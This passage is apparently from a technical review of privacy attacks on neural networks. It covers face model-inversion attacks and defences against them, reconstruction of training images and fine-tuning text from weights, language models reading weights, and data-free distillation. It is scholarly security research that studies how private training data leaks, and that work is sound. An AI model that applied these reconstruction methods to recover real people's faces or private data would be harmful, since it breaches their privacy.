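The CelebA generator shares poses, lighting and framing with the private photographs, but this would explain little of the gap, because the judge labels only 8.25% of pairs of different people from CelebA as the same person. More likely, this generator can produce the kind of faces on which the target works best, so the target's scores guide the search better. If so, suitable outside pictures help reveal what the target has learned, and also add details of their own.

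Even how the outside pictures are prepared matters. When Chen and colleagues trained their generator on FaceScrub and attacked a VGG16 trained on CelebA, the attack scored 13%. They suspected that the low resolution and poor lighting of many FaceScrub pictures were to blame. Li and colleagues later ran the same attack on the same kind of target, using a cleaned and aligned copy of FaceScrub, and scored 39%. Their version of the attack wasn't stronger in general, since it scored 63% with a CelebA generator, against 72% in the original paper.

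An attack can therefore score higher or lower depending on how closely the attacker's pictures resemble the private ones. Li and colleagues consider the usual test, which takes both sets of pictures from the same collection, too easy for the best attacks. A real attacker would rarely have such a close match.

### Why do two networks accept the same wrong face?

Ho and colleagues explain the false positives as the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack Type I*, changed a face so much that it no longer looked like the same person, while well-trained networks still recognised it as that person. They called this a Type I attack, after the statistical term for a false positive. If f is the classifier and o an ideal observer, the two kinds of altered input x′ satisfy

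ordinary (Type II): f(x′) ≠ f(x) and o(x′) = o(x)

Type I: f(x′) = f(x) and o(x′) ≠ o(x)

A reconstruction meets the second condition, with a private photograph of the target person as x, if the target model classifies it as that person but a viewer does not recognise them. Ho and colleagues call such reconstructions mathematically equivalent to images that meet this condition. This is correct, but it follows from the definition. An unaltered photograph of a stranger would also meet the condition if the classifier confused the stranger with the target person. The definition does not explain what in the image causes the error.

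Their transfer experiment is more informative. Adversarial examples made for one network often work on others trained for the same task. In the PPA set-up, an Inception-v3 evaluation model still classified 89.04% of the rejected faces as the intended person, and a MaxViT did so for 73.95%. As a control, Ho and colleagues paired real faces from FFHQ with randomly chosen FaceScrub names. The Inception-v3 predicted the paired name 0.94% of the time and the MaxViT 0.22%.

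The control rules out little besides coincidence. With 530 people to choose from, any classifier would match a random name about 0.19% of the time, but the target network has already assigned the reconstructions to the intended person. A fairer control would use photographs of strangers whom the target identifies as that person with high confidence. If the evaluation model also identified most of them as that person, the two networks would be confusing the same people, and there would be no need to suppose that the reconstructions contain anything adversarial.

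Evaluation models can respond to patterns that mean nothing to people. *SoK* (2025), a survey of reconstruction attacks, presents images that look like random noise but that an evaluation model classifies with high confidence. However, those images were made deliberately as counterexamples, and a face generator can't easily produce noise.

The rejected faces may therefore be informative even though they fail as portraits. Two separately trained networks presumably respond to something in them that also occurs in photographs of the person. If both networks recognise somebody partly by a heavy fringe and dark-rimmed glasses, a stranger's face with both would show those cues fairly accurately without showing the person in the training data. The judge would probably reject it, because the judge was instructed to allow for different hairstyles and glasses. The two networks could also share an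 accidental cue, because they trained on the same photographs.

Some results fit this reading. Chen and colleagues used a separate classifier to check the general attributes of their reconstructions. The reconstructions matched the target person on sex in 94% of cases and on looking young in 82%. The 96% for glasses is less impressive, because few celebrities wear them in photographs and a generator that never drew any might do about as well. Ho and colleagues also tested an attack that uses only the label the target model returns. The evaluation model still accepted 79.01% of the faces that the judge rejected, so an attacker doesn't need gradients to produce such faces.

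### A second kind of evaluation model

Adversarial training makes a network ignore faint patterns, so it can be used to test how much the evaluation model depends on them. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, scored the same PPA reconstructions from ResNet-152 target networks with two Inception-v3 evaluation models, one trained normally and one adversarially. A lower FaceNet distance means the face is closer to the person's photographs.

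| Target and private data | Normal evaluation model | Adversarially trained evaluation model | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, FaceScrub | 82.3% | 46.3% | 0.806 |
| Mild adversarial training, FaceScrub | 67.6% | 93.4% | 0.758 |
| Strong adversarial training, FaceScrub | 43.0% | 90.1% | 0.849 |
| Undefended, CelebA | 45.9% | 51.8% | 0.852 |
| Mild adversarial training, CelebA | 41.5% | 71.3% | 0.822 |
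| Strong adversarial training, CelebA | 26.6% | 73.4% | 0.887 |

The first row supports Ho and colleagues. On FaceScrub, nearly half of the normal model's acceptances disappear when the evaluation model relies less on faint patterns. But on CelebA the score rises slightly, so faint patterns can't fully explain the results on every dataset.

Smith and colleagues instead argue that the normal evaluation model greatly understates how much the adversarially trained targets leak, because it misses visible features of the face. The FaceNet distances give only limited support for this. Mild adversarial training brought the faces somewhat closer to the real person, but strong adversarial training left them slightly further away than those from the undefended network. The score of 90.1% may be inflated, because the target and the evaluation model have learned to use similar cues. Ho and colleagues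 found the same weakness in the standard score. Smith and colleagues treat neither evaluation model as the truth. Showing these faces to people would help settle how much the targets leak.

### Why some networks resist inversion

Many defences against inversion assume that a network leaks less if it retains less information about its training images. *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) tested this assumption in three ways.

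The researchers first measured the statistical dependence between the images and the activity inside networks with various defences. The most effective defences had hardly reduced it. When the researchers adjusted a defence called BiDO so that the dependence did fall in most layers, the attack's score rose from 78.0% to 81.5%.

Next, they shuffled the names on the training photographs, which forced the network to memorise each picture separately. It learned 99.6% of the wrong names, but inversion failed, with a FaceNet distance of 1.249 instead of 0.768. Inversion searches for what is typical of a class, and a class of randomly assorted faces has no typical person. The result shows that memorising isn't enough for this kind of attack to work, but other attacks might still recover the memorised pictures.

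Finally, they deleted 97.8% of the pixels in every photograph before training. The network still recognised 91.0% of test photographs, and PPA scored 59.2%. PPA scored 63.4% on an undefended network whose training they stopped early, at a similar accuracy of 91.7%. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the usual size in this research, the remaining 2.2% is about 1,100 pixels. A thumbnail 33 pixels square has about as many, and people can often recognise a face from that. Even so, the network never saw most of the detail in the finished reconstructions, such as the texture of the skin, so the generator must have supplied it.

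Torp and colleagues instead argue that a network resists inversion when it relies on non-robust features, which a tiny change to the input can reverse. Across undefended networks and three types of defence, vulnerability to such changes closely predicted the attack's score (R² of about 0.95).

To test cause and effect, they trained networks to rely on such features. At each step, a program finds a tiny change δ that makes the network mistake a photograph x of person y for another person, y′. Normal adversarial training would teach the network to keep answering y. Here the network learns to answer y′, by minimising

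L(x, y) + λ · L(x + δ, y′)

where L is the classification error and λ sets the weight of the second term. Of ten ResNet-152 networks, a random half got this treatment. The attack's average score was 84% on the untreated networks and 6.5% on the treated ones. This is strong evidence of a causal effect, at least on the standard score. FaceNet agrees that the faces got worse. In the tests by Smith and colleagues, its distance was 1.225 for such a network and 0.806 for an undefended one.

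The result seems to count against the view that invisible patterns produce the false positives, since a network that relies more on such patterns might then be expected to yield more faces that fool the evaluation model. But the treated network and the evaluation model may rely on different invisible patterns. A face generator may also be unable to draw most of them, since it discards nearly all of the target's gradient, as Peng and colleagues showed. PPA also keeps only those faces on which the target stays confident after random changes to the image, which should remove the most fragile patterns. If few invisible patterns reach the final images, coarser features, such as hair or the shape of the face, probably explain much of why the rejected faces fool the networks. A simple test would be to blur the rejected faces slightly and run both networks on them again.

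### Do defences remove information or mislead the search?

Some of the apparent success of defences comes from how researchers score them. TL-DMI, a defence that trains only the later layers of a network on the private photographs, reduced PPA's standard score on a ResNet-101 from 84.69% to 34.17%, but the judge's yes rate fell only from 28.68% to 25.09%. The defence mainly removed faces that the evaluation model accepted but the judge didn't.

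Some other defences stall the search by making a network overconfident about strangers. In *Confidently Wrong*, Zhang and colleagues studied three of these, including BiDO. Average confidence on strangers' faces was 0.42 for an undefended network and 0.60 to 0.90 for the defended ones. They then reduced the overconfidence by dividing all class scores by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax. If two classes have scores of 20 and 10, the first gets a probability of 0.99995 at T = 1 and 0.73 at T = 10. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the network's accuracy stays the same.

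As T rose from 4 to 35, the defended network's confidence on strangers fell from 0.90 to 0.37, and the attack's score rose from 29% to 84%. The weights did not change, so everything the attack needed was still in the network, and an attacker who has the network can also divide its scores by T. Conversely, making an undefended network more confident in the same way reduced the attack's score from 90% to 56%.

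Smith and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by changing the attack. They replaced its objective and made its steps ten times larger, but kept the same generator and target. On FaceScrub, this raised the score against negative label smoothing, one of the defences in *Confidently Wrong*, from 10.5% to 69.2%. The FaceNet distance fell from 1.217 to 0.796, so the faces did come closer to the person. On CelebA, the same change raised the score against this defence only from 34.0% to 35.9%.

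Resistance to one attack is therefore weak evidence that a network holds little information about a person. This also applies to Mixup, a training method that blends pairs of photographs and their labels. Zhang and colleagues recommend it because it reduced PPA's score from 85.93% to 10.93% without making the network overconfident. They tested it with two standard attacks. Smith and colleagues' altered attack raised the score against their own Mixup network from 48.8% to 90.6%. Zhang and colleagues' network might resist the altered attack better, since it was harder to attack with the standard one, but this has not been tested.

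The networks that Torp and colleagues trained to use non-robust features are the main exception. On FaceScrub, the altered attacks didn't raise the score above 5.8%, yet the network correctly identified 94.1% of real test photographs, almost as many as the undefended one. It had learned to recognise the people from cues that a face generator apparently can't reproduce.

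## Can the training examples themselves be recovered from the weights?

Researchers have recovered dozens of individual training images from the weights of small networks, but they needed some prior knowledge of the images. Face inversion, by contrast, is used to find what is typical of a class.

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, illustrated the difference with 20 points on a circle, whose labels alternated between two classes. They trained a small network to separate the classes and then tried to recover the points from it. A search for inputs with the highest or lowest output found 7 of the points, which happened to lie at a peak or trough of the output. Their own method found all 20. On images, the ordinary search produced noise or blurry class representatives, while theirs produced recognisable copies of particular training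 images.

### How the weights depend on the examples

The method relies on what happens when training continues long after the network has classified every training example correctly. Suppose the network has a single output Φ(θ; x), where θ is the weights and x is the input. The output should be positive for examples labelled y = +1 and negative for those labelled y = −1, so yΦ is positive whenever the network is right. The smallest value of yΦ over the training set is called the margin, and examples with this value are "on the margin".

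The usual loss for two classes, log(1 + e^(−yΦ)), never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the outputs further from zero. Nearly all the remaining loss comes from examples on or near the margin. An example with yΦ = 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much loss as one with yΦ = 20.

Haim and colleagues built on earlier theorems about networks whose output scales by a fixed power when all the weights are scaled together. As training continues, the weights of such a network settle into a fixed direction. After rescaling, they satisfy the standard conditions for a solution to this problem:

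minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i Φ(θ; x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example i

A solution has the smallest weights that still give every example a margin of at least 1. One of the conditions is

θ = Σ_i λ_i y_i ∇_θ Φ(θ; x_i)

Here x_i and y_i are the i-th training example and its label, and ∇_θ Φ(θ; x_i) is the gradient of the output for that example with respect to the weights. The coefficient λ_i is never negative, and is zero for every example not on the margin. The weights are therefore a weighted sum of gradients at the margin examples.

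For a linear classifier with output w·x, the gradient with respect to w is the input x, so w = Σ_i λ_i y_i x_i. Suppose the training examples are (1, 0) and (3, 2) with label +1, and (−1, 0) with label −1. The solution is w = (1, 0), which gives outputs of 1, 3 and −1. The example (3, 2) is not on the margin, so its λ is zero and it contributes nothing to the weights.

An attacker who has the weights but not the data can search for inputs that satisfy the equation. Haim and colleagues started from random candidate inputs, gave half of them each label, and adjusted the inputs and coefficients to minimise

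‖θ − Σ_j λ_j y_j ∇_θ Φ(θ; x_j)‖²

The attack adds penalties for negative coefficients and for pixel values outside the range from −1 to 1. The attacker doesn't need to know how many training examples there were, as long as there are at least twice as many candidates.

Two weights can't determine three training examples, but larger networks provide many more equations, one for each weight. The network that Haim and colleagues trained on small colour photographs had about 4.1 million weights, and its 500 training images contained about 1.5 million pixel values. Having more equations than unknowns makes recovery plausible but doesn't guarantee that only one training set fits.

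### Which images came back

Haim and colleagues trained one network to tell odd from even handwritten digits and another to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. Each network had three fully connected layers and trained on 500 images for a million passes through the data. The digit network reached 88.0% accuracy on test images, and the CIFAR-10 network reached 77.6%. For each network, the researchers show the 45 best reconstructions next to the most similar training images. The reconstructions are a little noisy but clearly show the same digits, animals and vehicles.

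These images are the best of 100,000 candidates per network, which the researchers produced by running the search 100 times with different settings. They picked the best by comparing the candidates with the real training images, which an attacker could not do. Many other candidates ended up as noise. The matches are still unlikely to be luck, because the good ones were concentrated among examples on the margin, as the theory predicts.

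Recovery became harder with more training images. The search was also harder for convolutional networks, then the usual design for images, so Haim and colleagues left those for later work. The method did work on a network with additional bias terms, which the theorem doesn't cover. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extended it to networks with more than two classes and to other loss functions, still with images of at most 32 × 32 pixels.

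According to *ImpMIA* (2025), later work also covered networks adapted from a pretrained model, but all these attacks were still limited to a few thousand training examples and simple networks. *ImpMIA* uses the same conditions for an easier task, in which the attacker already has a pool of candidate examples and only has to work out which were in the training set.

### Many training sets fit the same weights

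Haim and colleagues couldn't fully explain why their search found real training images, since nothing guaranteed a unique solution. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Prior, No Leakage* that there are infinitely many solutions without prior knowledge of the data.

The proof uses the fact that each hidden neuron outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. As long as the same neurons are active, the gradient in the equation is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Two examples with the same label and the same active neurons therefore affect the equation only through the total of their coefficients, λ₁ + λ₂, and their weighted sum, λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂.

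Suppose two training images have two pixels each, with the values and coefficients in the first row of the table below. If all the images in the table activate the same neurons, each row fits the weights equally well.

| Images | Coefficients | Total of coefficients | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4) | 1 and 3 | 4 | (2, 2) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 4 | 4 | (2, 2) |
| (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6) | 1 and 3 | 4 | (2, 2) |

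Replacing the first row with the second illustrates the *merge lemma*, which means an attacker's search can return one blend instead of two real images. Going from the second row to the third illustrates the *split lemma*, which replaces one image with two on either side of it. These images can be any distance apart, as long as the same neurons stay active and the classification doesn't change.

A split can move an image off the margin, which might let an attacker who knows the margin detect the split. But Refael and colleagues showed that if a two-layer network's training examples don't span the whole input space, then for any distance *r*, another set fits the weights, lies entirely on the margin, and has no image within *r* of any training image.

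Suppose such a network is trained on handwritten digits, and the corner pixel is black, with a value of 0, in every image. Its first-layer weights are sums of training images, so every weight on the corner pixel is also 0. An attacker could replace each image with two copies, one with a corner value of 1,000 and one with −1,000, and the equation would still hold. The condition that the training images do not span the whole space is easy to meet. A colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so 500 photographs can span at most 500 of the 3,072 dimensions.

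The theorem is consistent with the earlier successes because Refael and colleagues deliberately left knowledge of images out of their analysis, such as the fact that a pixel value of −1,000 is impossible. Haim and colleagues used such knowledge when they started their search at a suitable scale and penalised impossible pixel values. The allowed pixel range excludes the most distant alternatives, but it can't exclude merged images, because an average of valid images also has valid pixel values.

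Refael and colleagues also tested how much the attacker's knowledge matters. They trained a two-layer network on 500 random points at distance 1 from the origin, in 784 dimensions, and ran the attack from starting points at various distances from the origin. Recovery got worse the further the starting distance was from 1. The search objective ended between 330 and 332 every time, so an attacker couldn't have used it to tell which run had come closest to the real data. An exact solution would bring the objective to zero, so the searches may not have reached the alternatives that the theorem describes.

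For the second test, they altered the first-layer biases of the CIFAR-10 network from the 2022 study so that it behaved as if every training pixel had been shifted by a constant. They then ran the attack without a penalty on pixel values. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions vaguely resembled a few training images, and with a shift of 5 they resembled none. Many looked like averages of several training images, as one would expect from the merge lemma.

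Refael and colleagues suggest shifting the training data by a secret amount as a defence, but acknowledge that an attacker might be able to infer the shift from the network. An attacker could also try many shifts and keep any results that look like photographs.

The two studies seem to disagree about the effect of longer training, but both may be right. Refael and colleagues conclude that it makes a network less vulnerable, because the alternative training sets can lie further away as the network approaches an exact solution. Haim and colleagues found that it improved their reconstructions. Longer training also makes the real examples fit the equation better, which helps an attacker who knows enough about images to rule out the distant alternatives.

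### Comparing a reconstruction with the class average

If a reconstruction can be a blend of several training examples, its resemblance to the training data doesn't show that the method has recovered any particular example. A useful baseline is the mean image of the class, which anyone could compute from a collection of similar images. If a reconstruction is no closer to the original than this mean, it gives little evidence that the method has recovered more than the general appearance of the class.

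Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, used this baseline to test a method for finding wrong labels. The owner of a dataset uses the network's gradients to compute a few numbers for each training image (24 when there are ten classes) and sends them to an auditor. To test whether these numbers reveal the image, the researchers trained a second network, a decoder, to reconstruct it from them. The decoder had information about each example that an attacker with only the weights would lack.

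They measured closeness by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1/MSE)

where MSE is the average squared pixel error and pixels range from 0 to 1. The reconstructions scored 12.4 dB and the plain class mean scored 12.6 dB, which correspond to typical pixel errors of about 0.24 and 0.23. By this measure, the decoder did slightly worse than the average picture.

The class mean is hard to beat on mean squared error (MSE), even for a method that produces more realistic images. Suppose half the images in a class are (1, 0) and the other half are (0, 1). The mean, (0.5, 0.5), has an MSE of 0.25 against every image. Guessing (1, 0) every time gives an MSE of 0 for half the images and 1 for the rest, which averages 0.5, even though (1, 0) is a member of the class.

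The researchers therefore also checked how often a reconstruction was closer to its original than to any of 999 other images. This happened for 0.67% of the reconstructions, compared with 0.15% when the class mean was used in their place and 0.1% by chance. The numbers therefore contained slightly more information than the class, which the PSNR did not show. When the decoder received the network's final-layer features instead, the PSNR rose only to 12.8 dB, but the share of correct matches rose to 3.0%.

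The best images that Haim and colleagues recovered clearly go beyond this baseline, since one average animal and one average vehicle couldn't closely match dozens of different photographs. The blends from the shifted CIFAR-10 network are harder to judge, because an average of three training images contains more information about the training set than the class mean does but may not reveal any of the three.

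### Finding text that has the same effect

These searches adjust pixels by small amounts, which isn't possible with words. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead selects existing text from a large public collection. Its method, SELECT, needs a language model's weights from before and after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). Developers often publish both sets of weights but keep the fine-tuning data private.

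For classification tasks, the fine-tuned model first labels each passage in the collection. SELECT then estimates how training on each passage would change the weights of the last layer. It selects passages one at a time so that their combined effect would move the original weights towards the fine-tuned ones. Like the margin method, it searches for examples whose gradients add up to a known quantity, which in this case is the change in the weights.

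Morris and colleagues selected 1,000 Wikipedia passages this way for each classification task and trained the original model on them. The tasks were to sort news stories by topic (AG News), encyclopedia entries by subject (DBPedia) and film reviews by sentiment (IMDB). They also tested a model fine-tuned to predict the text of web pages. For that test they measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. The last column shows how far the selected text is from the true data, based on a numerical representation of meaning.

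| Task | Random text | SELECT | True data | Distance to true data, random and SELECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, accuracy | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% | 1.11 and 1.07 |
| DBPedia, accuracy | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% | 1.03 and 0.98 |
| IMDB, accuracy | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% | 1.16 and 1.13 |
| Web pages, perplexity | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 | 1.331 and 1.329 |

The selected text was much more useful for training than random text, but barely more similar to the true data. On AG News, SELECT chose passages from an encyclopedia and closed nearly two thirds of the accuracy gap between training on random passages and training on the real news stories. Morris and colleagues conclude that they recovered essential information about the fine-tuning data. That is reasonable if it means information about the task, but the results give little reason to think that a reader could learn from the passages what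 the original stories said.

How the passages work together also matters. Selecting the passages that individually best matched the weight change gave only 48.0% accuracy on AG News, lower than random selection, probably because many were nearly the same. This is another reason not to treat each selected passage as a likely training example. Different texts can produce similar weights, so downstream accuracy can't show whether a method has found the original examples. That doesn't undermine the aim of Morris and colleagues, who were looking for data that would train a model as well as the original data did.

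### Asking a language model to read the weights

A more direct approach is to give the weights to a language model and ask what data the network was trained on. In 2026, Takehi and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do this for several small networks. The model named the game that each of four networks had learned to play and the language that each of three text models had been trained on.

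Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. Claude received every weight as text, without the names of the dataset or classes, and could not run code. In the first test, it correctly identified the dataset for both standard CIFAR-10 networks, with 90% and 92% confidence.

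Other datasets suggest that much of this success came from the model's familiarity with CIFAR-10. The model also named CIFAR-10 for all three networks trained on photographs of fast food, a dataset with the same image size and number of classes as CIFAR-10. It mistook Japanese characters for the handwritten digits of MNIST, another well-known dataset. It gave photographs of animals as the training data for a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. One of that network's outputs stood for trees and responded to a green feature, and the model labelled it "frog".

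Ahmed then renumbered the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network, which doesn't change how it processes images. The model still grouped the four vehicle outputs together, so it was using real structure in the weights. But it named the classes in CIFAR-10's usual order, and its interpretations of all nine pairs of classes were wrong. When Ahmed scrambled the weights, the model still guessed CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence.

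The model recovered some properties of the training images. For a network trained on cats and dogs, it estimated the correlation between red and green values at 0.93 to 0.95; the true value was 0.932. The weights and stored statistics evidently contained this information, but the model drew many of the names from its memory of well-known datasets. Most of the tests were run only once, and a model that could run code might do better.

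*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) found a similar pattern with repeated attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 answered "English" in all 15 runs on three text models, only one of which had trained on English. Yet in the same runs it correctly identified the parts of the network that copy earlier text. It also recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained, and named the right Atari game in 14 of 20 attempts. GPT-6 Astra had identified the language in all six of its attempts, but the two studies also used different networks, so its better result may not reflect a better ability to read weights.

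## How well does a new network learn from the synthesised images alone?

A student trained only on synthesised images can learn to classify real ones, and the best such students do about as well as those trained on real data. But the results depend heavily on the student's design, how researchers make the images, and what else the teacher supplies.

### Seven students and 60,000 digits

Nikolaidis and colleagues published an early direct test in 2019. Their teacher was a small convolutional network that correctly classified 99.3% of the handwritten digits in MNIST. To synthesise a digit, they fed random noise into an untrained generator network and adjusted the generator's weights until the teacher's output for the chosen class passed 0.99. They then reset the generator and started again.

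Resetting alone gave little variety. In a test of 1,000 resets, the teacher assigned the generator's starting image to the same class every time. The researchers therefore pushed the image towards or away from a few randomly chosen classes before each search, so that searches for the same digit would start from different images.

Each image received a hard label, the class the teacher chose for it. The researchers trained seven kinds of student on 60,000 of these images and tested them on real digits.

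| Student | Accuracy after training on real digits | Accuracy after training on synthesised digits |
|---|---|---|
| Same design as the teacher | 99.30% | 95.51% |
| Same design, half as wide | 99.23% | 95.11% |
| Larger convolutional network, built from different components | 99.42% | 94.53% |
| Smallest convolutional network | 98.89% | 91.80% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 94.80% | 48.91% |
| Support vector machine | 94.04% | 39.71% |
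| Random forest | 92.12% | 23.20% |

The last three students are not convolutional. A multilayer perceptron connects every pixel to every unit in its first layer, a support vector machine draws boundaries between classes, and a random forest combines the votes of decision trees. All three learned to classify the synthesised images, but the rules they found mostly failed on real digits.

Since all seven students had the same images and labels, their accuracy can't depend on the images alone. Convolutional networks are built to treat a small pattern much the same wherever it appears, which probably steered the convolutional students towards features that real digits also have. The larger network did almost as well as the one with the teacher's exact design, so the student didn't need to match that design.

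Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest a more specific explanation for the support vector machine. Its boundaries depend on the training examples closest to them, and the synthesised digits come from regions where the teacher is very confident, which may contain few real digits. The boundaries could therefore be quite different from those learned from real digits.

The student also learned much less from each synthesised image than from a real one. A student with the same design as the teacher reached 92.5% accuracy with 400 real digits, but only 63.0% with 400 synthesised ones. It needed about 12,000 synthesised digits to reach 92.7%, and increasing the number from 60,000 to 80,000 raised its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

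Soft labels removed almost half of the student's errors in a later version of the experiment, in which the researchers varied the confidence at which each search stopped. A student trained on 120,000 of these images reached 96.47% accuracy with hard labels and 98.13% with soft labels.

The method also worked on the sleep recordings it was designed for. The researchers divided eight patients into two groups of four and trained a teacher and a student for each group. The students detected apnoea with 89.5% and 86.1% accuracy, at most a few percentage points below networks trained on the real recordings. A separate network could tell which group a real recording came from about 90% of the time, but it was right for only 56% to 59% of the synthesised ones. Nikolaidis and colleagues think this suggests that the synthesised signals leave out information about the patients. However, the network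 may have failed because these signals were unlike anything in its training data.

### Images pushed away from the real data

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested whether a student's success depends on synthesised digits resembling real ones by making them less similar, as measured by activity in the teacher's second-to-last layer. They alternated between steps that raised the class score and steps that moved the image's activity away from that of real digits of the same class. A student trained on 60,000 of these images still reached 94.33% accuracy, only 1.2 points less than with the original synthesised ones.

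This is surprising if one thinks of the images as imperfect copies of the training data. However, exaggerating the same features can also increase the distance. Suppose real sevens produce activity of (1, 0) in two units of that layer. A synthesised seven with activity of (5, 0) is at a distance of 4, yet it contains the same feature. Exaggeration would also raise the class score, so the search would tend to produce it. A measure that ignores the strength of the activity, such as the angle between the two patterns, would have made the test more convincing.

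Other networks agreed with the CIFAR-10 teacher about its synthesised images far more often than people did. The five people matched the teacher on only 16% to 40% of these images, but they correctly classified 84% to 93% of a sample of real photographs, so carelessness doesn't explain their low agreement. A network of the teacher's design matched it on 89% of the synthesised images, and two larger networks matched it on 75% and 69%, so networks of more than one design could use the information in the images.

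Pushing the CIFAR-10 images away from the real data made them harder to classify for all three networks and for three of the five people. After this change, the network with the same design as the teacher agreed on 75% of the images, the larger networks on 51% and 67%, and the people on 12% to 29%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

All three networks had learned from real photographs, so this tested whether they could classify the synthesised images, not whether a network could learn from them. It still shows that networks trained separately from the teacher can recognise the class of an image that means little to a person. A student could presumably learn from such images too.

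### DeepInversion's students

Yin and colleagues gave their students more than a class name for each image. The student learned to reproduce the teacher's full list of probabilities by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence

Σ_c p_T(c) · log( p_T(c) / p_S(c) )

where p_T(c) and p_S(c) are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to class *c*. The divergence is zero when the two lists are identical.

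On CIFAR-10 they added the ingredients of their search one at a time. The two VGG-11 columns share a teacher but have different students.

| What the search used | VGG-11 to VGG-11 | VGG-11 to ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 to ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class score only | 13.55% | 13.45% | 13.61% |
| Plus smoothness and size penalties | 36.59% | 39.67% | 29.98% |
| Plus stored statistics (DeepInversion) | 84.16% | 83.82% | 91.43% |
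| Plus disagreement between teacher and student | 90.78% | 90.36% | 93.26% |
| Accuracy of the teacher itself | 92.34% | 92.34% | 95.42% |

Students trained on images optimised for the teacher's class score alone did barely better than guessing on photographs, even though their training used all the teacher's probabilities. Images that the teacher classifies confidently, with a full set of soft labels, are therefore not enough by themselves to teach a student to recognise photographs.

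The statistics made the largest difference, but they didn't have to be very precise. When Yin and colleagues replaced the stored statistics with ones measured on 100 real photographs, the best VGG-11 student reached 90.5% instead of 90.7%. With a single photograph it still reached 84.3%.

The last component raised accuracy by 2 to 7 points by favouring images that the teacher classified confidently and the current student did not. These images depend on that student's remaining errors as well as on the teacher, so they may be very good for training that student without being the best illustration of what the teacher responds to.

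For ImageNet, Yin and colleagues synthesised 140,000 images from a ResNet-50 with 77.26% accuracy and trained a new network of the same design from scratch. It reached 73.8% accuracy after 250 passes through the images, which were blended using Mixup. They also compared several sources of images, using only 90 passes.

| Images shown to the student | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 215,000 | 76.1% |
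| MS COCO photographs | 127,000 | 72.3% |
| DeepInversion images | 140,000 | 68.0% |
| Images from BigGAN | 215,000 | 64.0% |

BigGAN is an image generator trained on real photographs. Its images scored about three times as high as DeepInversion's on the Inception Score, a common measure of realism and variety, but a student network trained on them performed worse than one trained on DeepInversion's images. More realistic images are evidently not always more useful for training.

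Photographs from MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes that was not made for this teacher, were more useful for training the new network than images synthesised from the teacher. This suggests that much of what the new network learns may come from the teacher's labels.

### Data-free distillation in 2026

Researchers call this kind of training *data-free distillation*, because the student network is not trained on the original data. It now works about as well as training on real data for older networks on small photographs. It worked poorly for newer designs for a long time, and the gap has only recently begun to close.

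*Beyond Statistical Priors* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on four families of networks. The methods included DeepInversion, the paper's own UniDFKD, and the older NAYER, which steers an image generator with a numerical representation of the class name. The table shows some of the results. ImageNet-100 contains 100 of the ImageNet classes, and ConvNeXt is a recent convolutional design.

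| Teacher and student | Dataset | Student trained on real data | DeepInversion | NAYER | UniDFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet to ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 95.20% | 89.69% | 95.21% | 95.33% |
| ResNet to ResNet | ImageNet-100 | 84.72% | 55.98% | 78.60% | 83.08% |
| ConvNeXt to ConvNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 97.41% | 69.84% | 73.69% | 94.47% |
| ConvNeXt to ConvNeXt | ImageNet-100 | 86.27% | 19.36% | 39.10% | 83.40% |
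| Vision transformer to vision transformer | CIFAR-10 | 94.01% | 53.34% | 85.86% | 93.91% |
| Vision transformer to vision transformer | ImageNet-100 | 83.20% | 3.60% | 39.30% | 71.16% |
| ConvNeXt to vision transformer | ImageNet-100 | 83.20% | 5.06% | 11.74% | 68.36% |

The older methods fail on transformers and ConvNeXt mainly because these networks lack batch-normalisation layers, which store the statistics those methods rely on. The networks are about as accurate as the ResNets or more so, so the failure doesn't show that they have learned less. With the same ConvNeXt teacher, the student's accuracy on ImageNet-100 ranged from 19% to 83% depending on the method. A student's low accuracy may therefore show only that the method failed to extract what the teacher had learned.

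To find out why the statistics help, He and colleagues also matched the statistics of one block of layers at a time and trained a student on the resulting images. Matching only the deepest block worked nearly as well as matching all of them, and matching the early blocks hardly helped. Statistics computed for single images formed a separate cluster for each class in the deep blocks but overlapped in the early ones. They conclude that the useful part of the statistics reflects an image's content more than its texture.

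UniDFKD replaces the statistics with three other aids. A language model, DeepSeek-V4, writes 200 descriptions of each class from its name, and CLIP's text encoder turns them into numbers that steer the generator. The method also assumes that objects usually appear near the centre of an image. The student learns to match both the teacher's probabilities and its map of which parts of an image support each class.

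The process uses no photographs directly, but CLIP learned from pictures as well as text, so the student's knowledge of what belongs to a class might come partly from CLIP. In one test with transformers on CIFAR-10, the text seems to have mattered less than the other two additions. Accuracy was 82.45% with none of the three, 92.69% with everything except the text, and 93.91% with all three. The text may matter more on ImageNet-100, which has more classes and images that are harder to synthesise.

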